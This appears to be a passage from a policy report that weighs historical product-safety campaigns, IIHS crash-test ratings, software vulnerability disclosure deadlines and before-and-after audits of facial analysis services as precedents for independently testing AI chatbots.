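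GM had better arguments against a recall. The trucks had met the federal standard for fuel leaks when new, and NHTSA estimated that the design caused only about five extra deaths from fire a year. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of a recall at $300 million to $1 billion. If a recall had prevented five deaths a year for ten years, it would have cost $6 million to $20 million per death prevented.

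The government dropped the case because it expected to lose in court, according to WardsAuto. Jalopnik's *Your GM Pickup Could Explode And Kill You* reports that FairWarning, a news organisation, counted at least 100 people who had died by fire in such crashes since then. Some of them might have died even in another make of truck. GM had corrected the design years before the broadcast, so the campaign was about the trucks already on the road, which GM never had to repair.

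### Children's sleepwear and toys

In July 1971 NBC News broadcast a test of burning children's clothes and interviewed a father whose son's pyjamas had caught fire. According to Retro Report's *Safety on Fire*, the government then gave makers of sleepwear for children up to age six until July 1973 to make it flame-resistant. The rule left the method to manufacturers, and many treated their fabrics with a chemical called Tris. The textile industry was right to worry about the chemicals needed to meet the standard, which it had warned might have unknown toxic effects, according to a congressman's letter in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *TRIS (Chemical Flame Retardant)*.

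In January 1977 Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames, who had developed a way to screen chemicals with bacteria, published evidence that Tris changed bacterial DNA. The National Cancer Institute then found that it caused cancer in rats and mice. In April, after petitions from the Environmental Defense Fund, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's clothing treated with Tris. In its announcement (CPSC, 1977), the agency estimated that 18 million treated garments were on sale and up to 120 million more might be in people's homes. It knew of no human cancer caused by Tris.

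The industry had stopped treating sleepwear with Tris in 1976, as concern grew, so the ban mainly affected existing stock. A court overturned the ban in June 1977, and the agency then had to enforce it company by company. Manufacturers never went back to that form of Tris, but they replaced it with a similar chemical, chlorinated Tris. Blum found that the replacement also changed bacterial DNA, and manufacturers voluntarily withdrew it from sleepwear. Decades later, researchers found chlorinated Tris in 36 of 101 baby products tested. The campaign had removed Tris only from sleepwear, and companies could still sell other flame retardants without testing whether they were safe.

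Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, an article about a new testing institute set up by Common Sense Media, nevertheless offers pyjama testing as a model for AI. Reed says that deaths of children from clothing fires fell from one a week to two a year within a decade, but doesn't separate the effect of the tests from other changes, such as the decline in smoking. More direct evidence came from CPSC, which reported in 1977 that children wearing flame-resistant sleepwear suffered significantly less severe burns. The fire rule probably protected children, but it also exposed millions of them to Tris, a suspected carcinogen that the article doesn't mention.

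Toy safety shows that a rule can fail when nobody checks the products. In September 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned toys coated with lead paint and cut the permitted amount of lead in paint from 0.5% to 0.06%. From 1986 the US Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group that now also tests AI toys, published an annual survey of hazardous toys. Yet in 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, some because of small magnets and others because of lead paint that had been illegal for 30 years.

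Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which lowered the limit for lead in paint to 0.009% and required independent laboratories to test children's products. The testing requirement probably mattered more, since the recalled toys had exceeded even the old limit. Congress had not required such tests despite two decades of annual surveys, though the surveys may have helped campaigners explain what was needed once the recalls made the subject urgent.

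### The Tesla Model 3

In May 2018 *Consumer Reports* declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3, mainly because the car took an average of 152 feet to stop from 60 mph, seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup needed. The problem appeared only after the first stop, which took 131 feet. The testers couldn't repeat that result, according to Green Car Reports.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a repair within days and discussed the results with Consumer Reports' head of car testing. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018) gives Tesla's explanation that the braking control system was poorly calibrated. Tesla sent a software update to cars wirelessly. When the magazine retested its own car, it stopped in 133 feet, and the magazine changed its verdict nine days after publishing the first one. Musk had promised that the brakes would be the best in their class, but Krisher (2018),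 in *Consumer Reports recommends 'buy' for Tesla Model 3*, noted that they still weren't.

Tesla's braking update is the older case most similar to a chatbot repair, because the company changed the software of a product that people already owned. It was also unusually easy, because stopping distance is a single number, Tesla had already achieved the required 133 feet in its own tests, and the company would earn a recommendation if it succeeded. The repair passed a retest one week later, but that test couldn't show whether the fix would survive future updates. Tesla was slower to deliver automatic emergency braking to some owners of other models, taking several months even though it had promised the feature as standard.

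### Rules, redesigns and repairs

| Case | New rule | Change to the product | Accuracy of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvair | Car safety law in 1966 | GM changed the suspension before the book | Government tests in 1971 contradicted the main charge |
| Samurai | Federal rollover tests in 2003, after a tyre scandal | Carmakers may have added a similar in-house test | Disputed; the weakness was common in its class |
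| GM trucks | None | GM moved the tanks before the broadcast; no recall | NBC hid the igniters, but the danger was real |
| Burning sleepwear | Fire standard from 1973 | Treated fabrics, many containing Tris | The fire danger was real |
| Tris | Ban in 1977, partly undone in court | A similar chemical replaced it | Animal tests supported the warning |
| Toys | Testing law in 2008, after large recalls | Independent tests before sale | Lead paint was a real and known danger |
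| Model 3 | None | Software update for cars already sold | Repeated tests supported it |

Only the Model 3 campaign quickly led to a repair of products people already owned. A wireless update costs little per car, whereas recalling GM's trucks would have required work on millions of vehicles. AI companies are closer to Tesla's position, which is a reason to expect faster repairs from them than from most manufacturers, but not broader ones.

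New rules covered far more products than any single repair, but they usually took years and often required another scandal. How good the rules were did not depend only on the accuracy of the demonstration. An exaggerated charge against the Corvair helped produce a broad safety law, while a fair warning about flammable pyjamas led to the use of a harmful chemical. *Dateline* and Ford's film both clearly misled viewers. The Samurai headline misled at least those readers who thought it was about everyday driving.

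### Campaigns that few people remember

We can't estimate from these seven cases how often campaigns work, because they are famous, and campaigns tend to become famous when they have results. Suppose that 10 out of 100 campaigns succeed, and that people remember eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Anyone who studied the 17 remembered campaigns would find a success rate of 47%, when the true rate was 10%.

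Many campaigns may have failed and been forgotten. According to a Consumers Union statement carried by The Auto Channel (1997), NHTSA twice refused to investigate rollovers in the Jeep CJ5, twice refused to do so for the Samurai, and closed a rollover investigation of the Ford Bronco II without taking action. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported on a longer list from the Center for Auto Safety. It contained 25 investigations, covering about 37 million vehicles, that NHTSA closed without a recall after asking for one. Campaigners compiled both lists to criticise the agency, so they left out petitions that succeeded or deserved to fail.

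Some of product testers' successes are forgotten. In 2016 *Consumer Reports* told Tesla that drivers might be unable to stop a car that was moving or parking itself with nobody inside. Tesla released a fix within a week, and the episode got far less attention than the dispute over the Model 3's brakes. If companies often repair products after a private warning, a history of public disputes will understate what testers achieve.

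To calculate a fair success rate, a researcher would need a list of campaigns drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. Petitions to NHTSA would be a good place to start, because the agency has to publish its reasons when it refuses one. The researcher could follow every petition from a given period and check whether the manufacturer changed the vehicle, even if the agency refused the petition. This would still miss campaigns that never petitioned the agency.

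## Measured effects of crash ratings and published software flaws

Crash testers publish a result for each model they rate, whether or not the maker later improves it, so selective memory distorts their records less than it distorts the history of campaigns. Security researchers who report software flaws under a deadline keep similar records. Analysts in both fields have used these records to measure how companies respond to published failures.

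### The small overlap crash test

Since 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has run a frontal crash test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012, virtually all new cars earned the test's top rating, "good". According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or another vehicle.

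In 2012 the institute added a test for frontal crashes that involve only the outer edge of the car. The car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps 25% of its width on the driver's side. The barrier misses most of the strong structure at the front, so the passenger compartment takes much more of the impact. Engineers rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on how far the structure intrudes into the compartment, the injury measurements from a dummy, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. At first only about 10% of vehicles were rated good, and 40% were rated poor.

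IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of these vehicles earned a good rating afterwards. The institute then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed as well on that side.

| Vehicle | Driver side | Passenger side (provisional) | Passenger side compared with driver side |
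|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Similar structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; door hinge pillar tore off |
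| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; door opened |

The passenger side is close to a control group, which studies of AI companies usually lack. It is part of the same car, from the same maker and year, but IIHS had not been rating it. If general progress in engineering had produced the better driver-side results, both sides should have improved together. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side, which might explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but hardly the 13-inch difference in the RAV4.

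IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4, and the car did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, explained that carmakers design many models for sale worldwide, and that countries where the driver sits on the right run that test on the right side. The RAV4 failed the small overlap test on the passenger side. No other organisation ran that test, and IIHS had been running it only on the driver's side.

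The effort model would lead one to expect this pattern from a predictable test, although the results don't show whether passenger protection had got worse or stayed the same. An outside inspection wouldn't have been enough to find the problem. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but still performed worse on the passenger side.

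The carmakers had a reasonable argument for strengthening the driver's side first. Every car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty, so this would protect more people. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged this approach in the short term if it let carmakers improve more vehicles quickly. But he also expected them to protect both sides eventually, and four years after the test began, several carmakers hadn't done so.

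### The passenger-side rating and the death rate

In October 2017 IIHS began to rate the passenger side as well, and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a marginal or poor structure. Five cars had inconsistent airbag protection, now the most common problem.

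Mueller thought that some manufacturers had paid attention when the institute said in 2016 that it might add the rating. They probably had, but the comparison is rough because the 2016 group consisted of small SUVs and the 2017 group of midsize cars, some of which may have been better all along. Sixteen months is also a short time to redesign a car's structure. Subaru's Outback earned a good rating in 2017, but its Forester, rated marginal in 2016, kept that rating through the 2018 model year.

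By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both the driver and passenger sides. The improvement lasted through several years of new models, so it would count as durable by most checks that could be applied to a chatbot. But IIHS achieved it only by adding the passenger side to its test, after waiting about four years for carmakers to extend the driver-side improvements on their own, which many did not do.

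In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, though the 5% figure was not statistically significant. They divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in frontal crashes that the police recorded. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to adjust for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

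The better structures probably reduce deaths by more than 12% in small overlap crashes, the kind they were built for. Federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the structures helped only in those crashes, the 12% overall reduction would mean 48% fewer deaths in them (0.12 ÷ 0.25).

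Other features of the cars could push the estimate the other way. Good ratings became common only gradually, so good-rated cars tend to be newer, and newer cars often have automatic brakes that make a crash less violent. The study's abstract doesn't list the car's age or other safety equipment among the factors Teoh controlled for. Teoh also works for the institute whose programme he evaluated. The study covered only drivers, so it can't be used to estimate how many passengers the 2017 rating saved. Despite these limits, it connects a published test score to deaths, which nobody has been able to do for a chatbot.

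The gap between "acceptable", the second-best rating, and "good", the best, was only one percentage point, so a manufacturer that spent heavily to move up may have added very little safety.

### Whether publication speeds up software repairs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for instance to take control of a computer. In computer security, a patch is any update that removes such a flaw, whether the repair is narrow or broad. People in the field have argued for decades about whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it at once, to pressure the maker, or report it privately first.

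Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated how publishing a software flaw affects how soon the software's maker releases a patch. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a source of security reports, and CERT, a centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to the makers. Publication made a maker that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws, and makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, were faster than the rest.

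If a software maker has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a given flaw, half of such flaws would have a patch by day 69. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one by day 28. That is a large effect, but only on speed, because a maker could release a patch six weeks earlier and still leave ten similar flaws in the same program.

A later analysis of the team's data makes the result less certain. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) covers flaws from 2001 to 2003. In a simple comparison, makers took longer to patch the published flaws than the private ones, the opposite of the team's result. The blogger suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that makers hurry to fix those. After adjusting for severity, year and type of maker in a hazard model, the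 blogger concluded that private reporting made patches take 35% longer on average, and 63% longer in an updated model.

The blogger seems to have read the model backwards. It estimates the chance of a patch, so the positive average effect of private reporting means that patches came sooner, in line with the simple comparison. The model's figure for open-source software is also positive, and Arora and Krishnan's team found that open-source makers were faster, which fits this reading. The effect of private reporting changed a great deal from year to year. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private reporting multiplied the daily chance of a patch by about 2.8 in 2001 and by about 0.7 in 2003. The model explained only about 15% of the variation, and a public database may leave out flaws that a maker heard about privately and never fixed, which would make private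 reporting appear to bring patches sooner than it does.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on the data and the year, so the 2.5-fold figure can't be assumed to hold for AI.

### Deadlines for publication

A sudden policy change allows a cleaner test because it affects every flaw reported after a certain date. The Zero Day Initiative buys information about software flaws from the people who find them and passes it to the software's makers. On 4 August 2010, it announced that it might publish any flaw that remained unpatched after six months. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared 81 flaws that the initiative reported in the 87 days after the announcement with 56 from an 87-day period about nine months earlier. The share that took more than six months to patch fell from 52% to 26%.

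Most of the later software makers acted before anything was published about their flaws, so the threat of publication seems to have prompted them. But the Zero Day Initiative also announced more flaws without a patch under the deadline, 12 of the 81 compared with one of the earlier 56. Google and the security firm Rapid7 also announced deadlines in 2010, so the initiative may not be the only reason for the faster repairs.

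Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that the average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Of the flaws that makers fixed, they fixed 84% within the 90 days and another 10% within a two-week grace period. Schoen warned that the team might have changed which products it examined, and that makers might act faster on its reports than on other people's because they know it will publish.

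The improvement did not continue steadily. Project Zero's *Reporting transparency 2025* lists flaws reported from June to December 2025. Makers met the 90-day deadline for about two-thirds of them, and completed repairs took 81 days on average. Project Zero's 2026 list, *Reporting transparency*, shows better results. By 3 November, 46 of that year's reports were more than 90 days old, and makers had fixed 37 of them (80%) in time. Six were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own products. The two lists cover different mixes of software, and a few very quick repairs to a small program for displaying fonts improved the 2026 figures.

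A public patch may not protect users right away. In Schoen's data, flaws in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, had a public patch after an average of 12 days, but users waited another 61 days for the release that contained it. Attackers could study the patch in the meantime. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, argued that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update. The team therefore began to announce that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without technical details, so that companies that build on the affected software would know to expect a fix.

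AI is now shortening disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out almost immediately what a patch repairs. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change for flaws that its models find in other people's software, cutting the deadline in January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline unpublished, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

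Software makers told Project Zero that a very short deadline would lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones from other sources, and that makers who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. AI companies could raise the same objections. Because of the software makers' warnings, Project Zero shortened its deadline in stages rather than all at once. It should become clearer in 2027 whether the makers were right, if they publish how long they take to fix flaws from other sources.

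### Help for attackers

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully published flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only in a limited way. Full publication brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and exposed a larger share of possible targets. The total number of attacks didn't change, according to a summary from Temple University, but they came earlier and were more concentrated, which is bad for anyone who hasn't yet installed a patch.

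Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. When somebody published working attack code before a patch came out, attackers got an average head start of 47 days, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Companies that used the software also took longer to deal with such flaws, even after a patch was available. The researchers noted that published code also helps antivirus firms recognise attacks, so some of the apparent increase in attacks may be due to better detection.

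These results don't contradict the evidence on deadlines. A software maker may fix a flaw faster when someone threatens to publish it, even if customers are slow to install the fix. Attackers also gain much less from learning that a flaw exists than from getting code that exploits it.

### Differences between these fields and AI

A chatbot company can usually update its product for all users at once, so it has no equivalent of WebKit's 61-day wait, except for models that people download and run themselves. The risk that publishing a failure helps attackers depends on the failure. There is a good case for telling the company first if a campaign group finds a trick for getting bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot, because other people could copy the trick as soon as it was published. Few people would gain from copying a test which shows that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to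 teenagers who ask an ordinary question, and delaying publication would mostly leave parents uninformed.

The crash ratings are harder to imitate, though Common Sense Media's new institute for testing children's AI products is modeled on them. The insurers who fund IIHS benefit when fewer people are hurt in any make of car, whereas a campaign group may gain more from a shocking result. IIHS also runs the same test on many models and publishes the good scores along with the bad, so a carmaker can't easily complain of being singled out, as Suzuki did over tests of the Samurai.

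A fixed test suits cars better than chatbots. A manufacturer that prepares for a known crash test has to build a stronger car, at least on the side the barrier hits, but a chatbot maker could prepare for known questions by training on the expected answers. Testers could keep the method fixed and change the questions, but they would have to show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones. They would also have to test far more often than IIHS does.

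IIHS could choose its next test by studying crashes that still killed people, and later check its ratings against police and federal records. There is no comparable record of people harmed after following a chatbot's advice. Without one, an AI testing institute can measure whether scores improve but has little way to tell whether it chose the right failures to test.

Silvanovich wrote that Project Zero and software makers often exchange several messages before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed, especially when the code runs out of public view, and the team will no longer make publication depend on that agreement. Most chatbots also run out of public view, and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. A deadline for fixing a chatbot would therefore need an agreed failure rate, such as no more than one dangerous answer in 200 attempts, measured on questions the company hadn't seen.

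## Before-and-after audits of facial analysis software

Facial analysis software estimates a person's sex, age or mood from a photograph. Several companies sell it as an online service that other firms build into their own products. In February 2018 two researchers published an audit showing failures in three of these services. That August, one of them and a colleague retested the three on the same photographs, along with two services the first audit hadn't covered. Together, the two audits are the closest thing in AI to a natural experiment, in which an event affects some companies and not others, but the experiment is a rough one because the researchers chose which companies to name.

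### The 2017 test

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined software that classifies faces as male or female. In the two existing photo collections they checked, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so software could score well overall while often failing on darker-skinned women. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and they counted types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker. About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women.

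In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. Their error rate is the share of people in a group whom the software assigned to the wrong sex. (The paper defines it as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that are wrong. The totals add up only on the simpler reading. For Microsoft, errors on 10.7% of 566 women and 2.6% of 704 men come to about 79, or 6.2% of everybody, close to the published 6.3%.)

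The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, while the rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but between 61% and 72% of the mistakes.

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included 91 lighter-skinned people. They found the same pattern, and Microsoft's service made mistakes only on darker-skinned women in these portraits. They didn't conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, because it may be correlated with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training photos.

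Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, lists the audit among its research. These interests matter less than in most demonstrations, because a company could rebuild the test and check the score for itself.

### Advance notice and the retest

The auditors used a form of coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names left out. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, which was two weeks after the article. Microsoft released its new version 189 days after the notice, and Face++ released its own after 190.

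The auditors named three competitors at once, giving each a reason to fear that the others would improve first. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates a day apart, which fits this idea but could easily be a coincidence.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported the 21 August 2018 retest in *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested software from Amazon, whose sales of face recognition to police had recently become known, and Kairos, a small company that had commented publicly on the first audit.

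| Service | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.50% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.37% | Unknown |

Microsoft's service misjudged about 56 of the darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018. IBM's errors for the same group fell from about 94 to 46. Total error also fell at the three named companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

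IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that the audit prompted the updates than the timing is. A company would have little reason to credit a critic for work it had already planned, although it may like to appear responsive. Both companies also stressed the need for more varied training data. IBM's search for such data caused a new problem, because it built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

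### What the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can support

Measuring the effect of being named requires subtracting the unnamed companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 31% in August 2018. If it was the same in 2017, Amazon made no progress while its named rivals removed at least half of their errors. If it was 55% in 2017, Amazon improved by more percentage points than IBM or Microsoft without anyone naming it.

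Another reason Kairos is an imperfect comparison is that publicity about the first audit had reached the company, even though the auditors hadn't named it. Its founder had written publicly about the audit and said that the subject mattered to him personally. Kairos's error rate was only 5.5 points above IBM's, so the contrast between named and unnamed companies depends heavily on Amazon, which the auditors had picked because it was already controversial.

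Amazon's software improved after the company was publicly named, as the other three companies' software had. The retest named Amazon in 2019, and by 2021 independent researchers measured an error rate of 3.3% for darker-skinned women on the same portraits, down from 31.37%. Amazon was also under pressure from shareholders and civil rights groups by then, so the audit wasn't its only reason to act.

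### Why IBM reported 3.46% and the auditors 16.97%

IBM published its own error rate for the new version, using portraits it had assembled to match the audit's. The rate for darker-skinned women was 3.46%, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

Most of the difference probably arises because IBM counted only guesses to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every guess. In the 2017 results, IBM's scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women, so a 99% cut-off would remove many of the faces that were hardest for the software to classify.

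In a hypothetical example, the software misclassifies 17 of 100 darker-skinned women. It reports more than 99% confidence for 58 of the women and gets two of those wrong. The error rate is 17% for all 100 women and 3.4% for those 58.

IBM's method is fair for customers who also discard uncertain guesses and have another way to handle the people affected, but it misleads anyone who uses the software as it comes. IBM could have resolved this by publishing the share of guesses in each group that fell below the cut-off.

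### Whether the improvement reached other photographs

The named companies might have overfitted to the audit, improving on its portraits without improving much on other faces. The auditors hadn't given the portraits to any company before the retest, but their paper contained everything needed to collect them again from the parliaments' websites, as IBM's own version of the test shows.

In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) warned that companies might already have trained their software on the portraits. They tested Microsoft's and Amazon's software on both the portraits and a large collection of mugshots, and compared it with an open-source model they had trained themselves without the portraits.

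| Service | Error for darker-skinned women, parliament portraits | Error for African-American women, mugshots | Error for white men, mugshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Open-source model | 19.6% | 17.2% | 0.7% |

The open-source model did slightly better on the mugshots than on the portraits, so the mugshots don't seem to be harder in general. Amazon's error rate was twice as high on the mugshots, as expected if the company had partly fitted its service to the portraits. Microsoft's results show no sign of such fitting. Both companies did far better on the mugshots than the open-source model, which suggests that their improvements carried over to other photos, although nobody knows how they would have scored on mugshots in 2017. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) tested Amazon's gender labels on another set of photos and also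 found an error rate of 7% for African women and zero for white women.

Microsoft's 4.1% error rate is higher than the 1.5% from 2018, which could reflect a small regression or a difference in scoring. Raji and Buolamwini left out photos in which the software found no face, while Qiu and colleagues counted a missing answer as an error, at least for the mugshots.

Face++ had made the largest gain of the three on the portraits, but *Two-Face* (2021) reported that it had a gap of 21.25 points to the disadvantage of Black women on a different set of standardised portraits. Amazon also had a considerable gap on that set, but Microsoft did not.

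The first audit compared Africans with northern Europeans, so South Asians are a good test of whether the services' improvements extend to people it left out. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, collected photos of 6,579 professional cricketers from eight countries. Among players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ each classified at least 98.8% of the men correctly, but Microsoft classified only 88% of the women correctly, Amazon 82% and Face++ 61%. On celebrity photos from an earlier audit, the difference in accuracy between men and women was less than one percentage point for all three services.

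Microsoft's service made no mistakes on a set of standardised portraits of Indian people that Jaiswal and colleagues also tried, so its errors with the cricketers must have something to do with the kind of photograph, and perhaps with how sportswomen dress and wear their hair. Face++ had a gap of 19 points even on the standardised portraits, so the simpler explanation, that the company had repaired its software only for the groups in the audits, fits better there.

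On this evidence, Microsoft made something close to a lasting improvement in gender classification, though with weak spots. Amazon's was large but uneven. Face++ seems to have made a fix that worked well mainly on photos like those in the audits.

### Tasks that the first audits didn't cover

The same companies also sold software for other facial analysis tasks. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested services on five tasks in October 2019, using photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. It included Clarifai, which no public audit had covered before. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the groups on which each service did best and worst.

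| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 19.10 points |
| Age, within eight years | 29.47 points | 29.10 points | 11.21 points |
| Recognising the celebrity | 3.90 points | 6.71 points | 10.50 points |
| Smiling or not | 8.02 points | 9.75 points | 3.00 points |
| Finding the face | 4.25 points | 0.75 points | 0.50 points |

The test used 20 photos of each celebrity, and Microsoft's gap on gender amounts to one photo in 400. On age, Microsoft's and Amazon's software were both least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that were audited, much as carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested.

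Age is also harder to guess. All three services had their lowest accuracy on it, between 55% and 74%, while Microsoft and Amazon classified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A service that makes almost no mistakes can't have a large gap between groups, whatever its maker's priorities. But difficulty doesn't explain everything, since Clarifai was slightly less accurate than Amazon on age overall and its gap was less than half as large.

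The groups in the photos also differed in age, which makes the results harder to interpret. The lighter-skinned women were 32 years old on average, the darker-skinned women 37, the lighter-skinned men 39 and the darker-skinned men 41. Microsoft did best on lighter-skinned women, the youngest group, so part of its gap may reflect the celebrities' ages rather than their skin color. Age is a weaker explanation for Amazon's gap, because Amazon did best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, whose average ages were only two years apart.

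Age scores from before 2018 would help to decide between these readings. If the age gap was already 29 points, the companies had improved gender classification without narrowing the age gap. If it was 45 points, they had improved both, but age classification needed more improvement. Without such scores, the results show that good performance on the audited task did not predict good performance on the others, but they do not show that the audit caused the difference.

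Clarifai's 19-point gap on gender is more useful. Like Amazon and Kairos, Clarifai was a company that nobody had named and that still had the old problem, in its case 20 months after the first audit made the news. It may just have had less money for data than Microsoft and Amazon, but the publicity about its competitors evidently hadn't been enough to make it fix a weakness its engineers could have read about.

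### Recognising people

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, though newspapers often described it as a study of face recognition. A gender classifier sorts one photo into one of two categories. Face recognition software judges whether two photos show the same person by turning each photo into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the two lists are. A company can retrain a classifier without changing its recognition software.

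The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined face recognition separately. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million government photos of 8.5 million people. The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, where it matches photos of two different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

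With good-quality photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. Women had more false positives than men. The consequences of an error depend on how the software is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

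People drew opposite lessons from these results. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, emphasised in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Buolamwini called the study a "comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that bias had been overcome, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The data support both readings because the algorithms differed so much. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports NIST's observation that the fairest algorithms for searches were also among the most accurate. A police force therefore needs results for the particular algorithm it uses, since that algorithm may perform differently from the industry average or the best product.

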